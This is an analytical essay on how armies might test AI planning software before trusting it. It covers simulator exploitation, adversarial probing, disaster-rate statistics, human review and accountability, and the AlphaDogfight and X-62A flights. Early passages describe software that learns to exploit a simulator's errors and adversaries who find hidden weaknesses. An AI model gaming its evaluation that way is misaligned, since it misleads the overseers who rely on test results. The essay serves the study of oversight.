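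Testing the system on unseen scenarios is probably the cheapest way to improve a trial. People outside the programme write new problems after the developers have frozen the system, and keep them sealed until the trial. This mostly rules out memorised answers. But if the new problems run in the old simulator, a system that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors can still do so.

Organisers can catch those errors by replaying winning plans in other simulators. Hanley recommends having different teams model the same situation, or having one team use several models. In the example of the 1,000 equally good plans, the plan that showed 82% in the first simulator could be expected to show only 50% in a second simulator with unrelated errors. Real simulators may share errors, though, for instance if they all use the same manufacturer's figures for a missile. Perla warns that even when many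 games about the same conflict give the same result, somebody has to check whether the result comes from the real world or from how people built the games. And if all the simulators leave out politics, none of them can show how a plan would affect an ally.

The size of an advantage matters too. According to Hanley, American operations researchers in the Second World War thought a real improvement unlikely unless they calculated results at least three times better than those they had observed. By that standard, software that cuts simulated losses from 200 to 180 provides little evidence of a real improvement, while a cut to 60 would justify further study. The rule would reject some small, real improvements, but it reduces the risk of mistaking a modelling error for progress.

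Opponents who adapt can reveal weaknesses that a single match would miss. They need time, a copy of the system and a reward for beating it. They should also be free to train programs to attack it, because people may not find the weaknesses by themselves. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before their programs did. Even a determined opponent risks only losing the game, so a trial can't show how an enemy government would behave with its survival at stake.

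Field exercises test whether people can carry out the plan. Trucks break down, radio messages arrive garbled, and a battalion takes four hours to cross a bridge when the software predicted one. But exercises also differ from combat. Hanley cites comparisons by Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, in which data from structured exercises and combat differed by factors of three, five, seven or more. Troops in an exercise know nobody is trying to kill them, and the organisers may restrict the opposing side, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002.

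Forecasts of real events avoid the simulator altogether. The software and a staff could each receive the same intelligence about a war in progress and record, for example, the chance that a certain town will fall within 30 days. No adjudicator has to imagine the result. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability $p_i$ and what happened, with $o_i = 1$ if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

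$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. An 80% forecast that a town will fall scores 0.04 if it falls and 0.64 if it holds, while somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Over a few hundred questions, the software and the staff would build records that anyone could compare. The questions would have to be varied, because twenty forecasts about the same offensive could all be right or wrong for one reason.

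A good record would be fairly strong evidence that the software accurately models how wars develop, and Perla thinks real-world success matters most. But it would not test the software's own plans, because the armies in those wars would be following somebody else's.

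## Why planners may ask for more than a win

A win rate counts every defeat the same, whether a battalion fails to cross a river and returns to camp or the enemy traps a whole division on the far bank and takes 10,000 prisoners. A planner might reasonably prefer a staff that loses more often but rarely loses badly.

### Rare disasters

Suppose an AI system suffers an ordinary defeat in 30% of operations and a staff in 45%. A disaster, such as the loss of a division or a war with a third country, follows in another 1% of the AI's operations and 0.1% of the staff's. (These figures are invented.) If an ordinary defeat costs 1 and a disaster costs $D$, the expected cost of an operation is

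$$\text{AI: } 0.30 + 0.01D \qquad \text{Staff: } 0.45 + 0.001D$$

The AI and the staff have equal expected losses when $D = 0.15/0.009$, or about 17. If a disaster is more than about 17 times as bad as an ordinary defeat, the AI is the worse choice even though it wins more. If a disaster is as bad as five defeats, the expected loss per operation, measured in ordinary defeats, is 0.35 for the AI and about 0.46 for the staff. At 100 defeats, it is 1.30 for the AI and 0.55 for the staff.

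$D$ depends on the decision. A badly planned supply run can do only limited damage, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, like the ones in Payne's games, $D$ could be in the thousands. The same software could therefore be a good choice for one job and a terrible one for another.

A short trial will usually show the AI's advantage but not its risk of disaster. If each operation has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of seeing none in 20 operations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In 100 operations, it is still about 37%.

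To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$ after a run of trials without a single disaster, an organiser needs enough trials that such a clean run would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate were $p$:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For $p = 0.001$, this gives $n = 2{,}995$ trials, close to the approximation $3/p = 3{,}000$. A test that allows one disaster would need about 4,700.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand replays of one river crossing mostly test that crossing. And the formula can bound the risk only of disasters that the simulator can produce.

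### One error in many headquarters

An army that buys the best planning software will probably install it at every headquarters, which changes how errors combine across them. If 20 headquarters each have their own staff, and each staff has a 5% chance of overlooking the weight limit of a type of bridge, then on average one headquarters will make the mistake. If the staffs err independently, five or more will make it only about once in 400 cases.

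If all 20 headquarters instead use the same software, with a 5% chance that it contains the same mistake, the average number making the mistake is still one. But in 5% of cases, all 20 send their tanks onto bridges that can't hold them. An army can usually survive one failed crossing, but 20 on the same day could lose the campaign. A trial of a single headquarters can't detect this difference, because its chance of making the mistake is 5% either way.

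Human staffs aren't independent either, because their officers went to the same schools and read the same manuals. Shared software has one advantage, since engineers who find the error can correct it everywhere at once, much faster than retraining 20 staffs.

An enemy may find a weakness in the software before the staff using it does. The War on the Rocks essay on AI in headquarters points out that an enemy can use decoy formations and false signals to mislead a staff that trusts its software, without tampering with it. A decoy that fools one copy of the software will probably fool the others.

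### When the network fails

Planning software often depends on a network, and the enemy will try to cut it. According to the same essay, duplication among people helps a headquarters survive severed links or the loss of a section chief in a crisis. A headquarters that has replaced most of its planners with software has less of this protection. The essay also warns that a staff may lose the habit of planning without machines, and then be unable to do so when the network fails or the data goes bad.

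The loss of skill matters more than the loss of the network. Leaving disasters aside, the AI in the invented example succeeds in 70% of operations and the staff in 55%. Say that after two years of relying on the software, the staff succeeds only 25% of the time without it. If the network is down for a share $q$ of operations, the headquarters does worse than it would have done without ever buying the software when

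$$0.70(1-q) + 0.25q < 0.55$$

which means when $q$ is more than a third. If the staff had kept up its skills and still succeeded 55% of the time alone, no amount of lost connection would leave the headquarters worse off than before. Outages won't come at random, though. An enemy who can cut the network will do it on the morning of the attack, when a bad plan costs most.

Some remedies are fairly easy. The army can run the software on computers inside the headquarters and make staffs plan without it every few weeks. A larger staff may plan better after losing its network, but a smaller one needs less equipment and sends out fewer signals, so the enemy has more trouble finding it and hitting it with a missile.

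### Plans nobody can check in time

Human review is the usual answer to worries about bad plans. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Planning has the same problem. If software writes ten plans in a few seconds and the commander needs one in 20 minutes, an officer who takes five minutes for a serious check can check only four. At the 3% failure rate of the best tool in DASH-3, there is a 17% chance that at least one of the other six wouldn't work.

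The officer can discard the six unchecked plans. Doing so loses little if the other four differ from one another, and it suggests that planning software should offer fewer options.

Making sure that the checks work is harder. Officers who review a finished plan have to find the shaky assumptions they would already know about if they had written it themselves. War on the Rocks argues that better models could make this worse, because coherent writing can hide a weak assumption. It cites work by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University on how little protection a "human in the loop" gives when the software's design pushes people to agree with it. A reviewer who sees only one bad plan in about 33 may also stop looking hard, though a well-run staff could test for that by planting bad plans.

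### Who answers for the decision

The law of war requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate the harm, but it can't be put on trial for getting the comparison wrong. A commander who could be tried has a strong reason to ask difficult questions before approving a plan. Everyone has less reason to ask them if responsibility is spread between a vendor, a programme office and an officer who clicked "approve".

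This objection would hold even if the software never caused a disaster, but it doesn't rule out delegation. Commanders already answer for plans that their staffs wrote, and no general checks every fuel figure. A commander does need to understand the main reasons for a plan and the main ways it could fail, well enough to reject it.

China's military newspaper takes a similar position in public. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the PLA Daily and found that the number of articles saying a human commander should have the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. One 2025 article said that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim counted keywords in an official newspaper, so the figures show what the military is willing to print, and officers may privately disagree.

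The main American rule on the subject has been Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed measure of "appropriate", and because it covers weapons, software that drafts a campaign plan falls largely outside it. The Pentagon can also revise its own directives, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. In October 2026, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for guardrails to be written into the annual defence bill, where the Pentagon couldn't change them by itself.

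American officials disagree about how fast to adopt military AI. In AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, provided people were confident that it would direct violence only where they intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has demanded that the Pentagon be free to use AI in any lawful way, and told an audience in January that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two positions are compatible in principle, since a lawful use can still be unwise. Bradley's caution was also about lethal force, and his command's chief buyer was happy to give AI the mundane work.

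### AlphaDogfight and what followed

Air combat shows what an armed force may do after a machine wins. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, staged simulated dogfights between an experienced F-16 pilot and Heron Systems' AI agent, which had already beaten seven other companies' agents. The agent won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

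The pilot, call sign "Banger", was a strong opponent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently finished the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He never hit the agent's aircraft, but he lasted longer each round as he learned how it fought.

The conditions helped the agent. Aviation Today (2020) noted that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which a pilot never has in combat. The two sides could use only guns. Air Force training rules bar pilots from passing within 500 feet of another aircraft, and Banger had built his habits around rules like this, while the agent could ignore them. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, praised the agent's skill "in this limited environment". He thought even a perfect, finished system would take about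 ten years to reach a combat jet.

AI agents first flew a real fighter, a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA, in December 2022. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights up to September 2023. The team also trained the agents to follow safety and combat-training rules. The dogfights against a crewed F-16 began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over but didn't need to during the dogfights. When the Pentagon announced the flights in 2024, it didn't say who had won.

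Later flights addressed another gap in the simulation, which had given the agents perfect information. In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A through 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). A parallel programme tested stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that people set. The X-62A will next get a radar and modern data links, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

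By July 2026, nearly six years after the 5–0 win, an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a switch that lets the pilot take back control. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the programme's outgoing manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in war (DARPA, 2026).

The Air Force is already buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed ones, though it is still testing them and has limited their software's role. It awarded production contracts in June 2026 and wants 500 of the jets ready for combat by 2032. In October, an F-22 pilot gave one of them broad instructions and its software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* explains that higher-level tactical decisions stay with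 the crewed aircraft.

Planners can't copy this sequence exactly, because a bad campaign plan may take days to go wrong and can't be undone with a switch. The nearest equivalent would be for software and a staff to plan the same field exercise separately, with the troops following the staff's plan. In later exercises the troops could follow the software's plan, with an experienced officer ready to stop it.

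### The double standard

No human staff has ever met the standard of 3,000 trials without a disaster. At three working days per trial, one staff would need about 36 years to finish. Nobody knows whether real staffs cause disasters in 0.1% of operations, 1%, or more. In DASH-3, fewer than half of the officers' options were viable. A ministry that requires proof only from software may keep the worse planner because it is used to it.

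This is a good objection, because the 0.1% disaster rate that made the staff look safe was invented, and no army has measured such a rate. If the staff's true rate were 1%, the same as the AI's, the AI would be better at any value of $D$. The fair test is whether the software is more dangerous than the staff it would replace, so the ministry has to look equally hard for disasters caused by the AI and by the staff.

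It is still reasonable to ask for somewhat more evidence from planning software than from human staffs. Armies have centuries of experience of how staffs fail and have built checks around those failures, but they have very little experience with how the software fails, and its errors can appear in 20 headquarters at once. These reasons don't justify a standard that no planner, human or machine, could meet.

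Delaying the AI's use can also lead to deaths. Suppose an army at war carries out 120 operations a year, and each ordinary defeat leads to 100 more deaths than a success. At the earlier rates, the AI would prevent 18 ordinary defeats a year, saving 1,800 lives, but cause about one extra disaster. If a disaster adds as many deaths as ten ordinary defeats, the extra disasters cause 1,080 deaths a year, so each year of further testing leads to 720 more deaths on balance. If it adds as many as 50, they cause 5,400 deaths, and waiting saves 3,600 lives a year. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore disagree only about how many deaths a disaster would cause.

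Evidence from real use also supports the case for moving quickly. AP reported on a case study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history, with 2,000 fewer people. Human operators still made the crucial decisions. The military has already adopted AI for some tasks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, Palantir's software platform, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran.

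### If a rival adopts first

Supporters of rapid adoption also worry about losing to an enemy who tests less. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, sets the White House's wish to "aggressively adopt" AI against China's effort to become a world-class military power. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose."

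Kendall had just described fighter combat, where a pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and software needs far less. A safeguard that adds half a second could lose a dogfight. A 20-minute check is much less likely to lose a campaign that took days to plan, though that delay could matter in air defence or a fast exchange of missiles. The argument is therefore strong for some tactical decisions but weaker for strategic ones.

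It also matters whether the rival's software works. Defense One (2025) describes War Skull, a Chinese wargaming system whose second version dates from 2020, and calls its value in real combat uncertain. It also describes a tool from a police engineering university that combines a language model with task planning. According to a study of Chinese procurement requests cited by Lim, China's leaders may want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim doubts that it will. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software would process those false reports as if they were true. This is less of a problem for systems that rely on sensors, such as targeting systems, so a rival could have poor planning software but excellent targeting.

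In 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that engineers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had created an AI commander with supreme authority over Chinese forces in large computer wargames. Chen wrote in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that it imitated human commanders, including their flaws, and was strictly confined to the laboratory. Chen noted that only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the Chinese armed forces.

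The engineers describe their own system more modestly. In *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) write that simulations for testing joint plans are hard to run without people because they lack software that can make a commander's decisions. Their virtual commander stands in by imitating how a human commander thinks. The abstract presents a framework and several models but mentions no match against officers and no use outside simulations.

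Even a perfect stand-in wouldn't show that AI commands better than people, and the project is very weak evidence that China is about to put an AI in command. The press account also needs care, because in January 2024 Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* accused the same newspaper of completely misrepresenting a different paper from the same journal. That doesn't prove the later report wrong, but it makes the engineers' version safer to rely on.

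### A pilot headquarters

An army could learn about most of these risks by trying the software in one headquarters first. War on the Rocks proposes such a trial for the Pentagon. AI would take over much of the work of producing information, such as collecting data and preparing briefings, while most of the people who coordinate that information and answer for it would stay. Experienced officers who can challenge the software would be cut least, because their job would shift from building the analysis to questioning it.

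The proposal makes sense because a headquarters that works with the software for a year can show things that no match can, such as whether officers still catch errors in the sixth month and how well they plan after the network goes down. The evidence would be more convincing if the army also followed a similar headquarters without the new design and gave both the same surprises, including decoys and days without a network. One pilot would still reveal little about rare disasters. Even if the headquarters planned 100 operations without a disaster, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

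### Adviser, planner, decision-maker

How much evidence to ask for should depend on the AI's role, because the role affects people's chances of catching errors before they do harm. An AI adviser supplies ideas and criticism to a staff that still writes its own plan. An AI planner writes the plan, and officers review it before the commander approves it. An AI decision-maker issues orders that take effect unless somebody stops them.

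If people prevent a share $c$ of the disasters the AI would otherwise cause, its expected loss becomes $0.30 + 0.01(1-c)D$. The table uses invented values of $c$.

| Role | Share of would-be disasters caught | AI is the worse choice if a disaster costs more than | Failure-free trials needed to hold disasters below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 90% | never, on these figures | 299 |
| Planner | 50% | about 38 defeats | 1,497 |
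| Decision-maker | 0% | about 17 defeats | 2,995 |

The trials in the last column test the software alone. Because the staff stops nine out of ten disasters, an adviser's raw disaster rate can be as high as 1%, and 299 clean trials are enough. A decision-maker needs ten times as many.

The table assumes that review doesn't make good plans worse. That may be optimistic, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a better AI tended to do worse than the AI alone. If officers reject enough good plans, they could lose much of the AI's advantage in ordinary operations, and a ministry would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth that loss.

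Organisers can estimate $c$ by planting serious faults in the software's plans and counting how many the officers find. Twenty faults aren't enough, because if officers find 18 of them, the estimate is 90% but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If $c$ is 68%, the AI becomes the worse choice once a disaster is more than about 70 times as bad as a defeat.

They should also repeat the test under wartime conditions, because time pressure can make the software the decision-maker in practice without anyone choosing to give it that role. An officer who normally has an hour to review a plan may have two minutes in combat. If two minutes is too short to find a planted fault, $c$ has fallen to zero, and the software needs the evidence required of a decision-maker.
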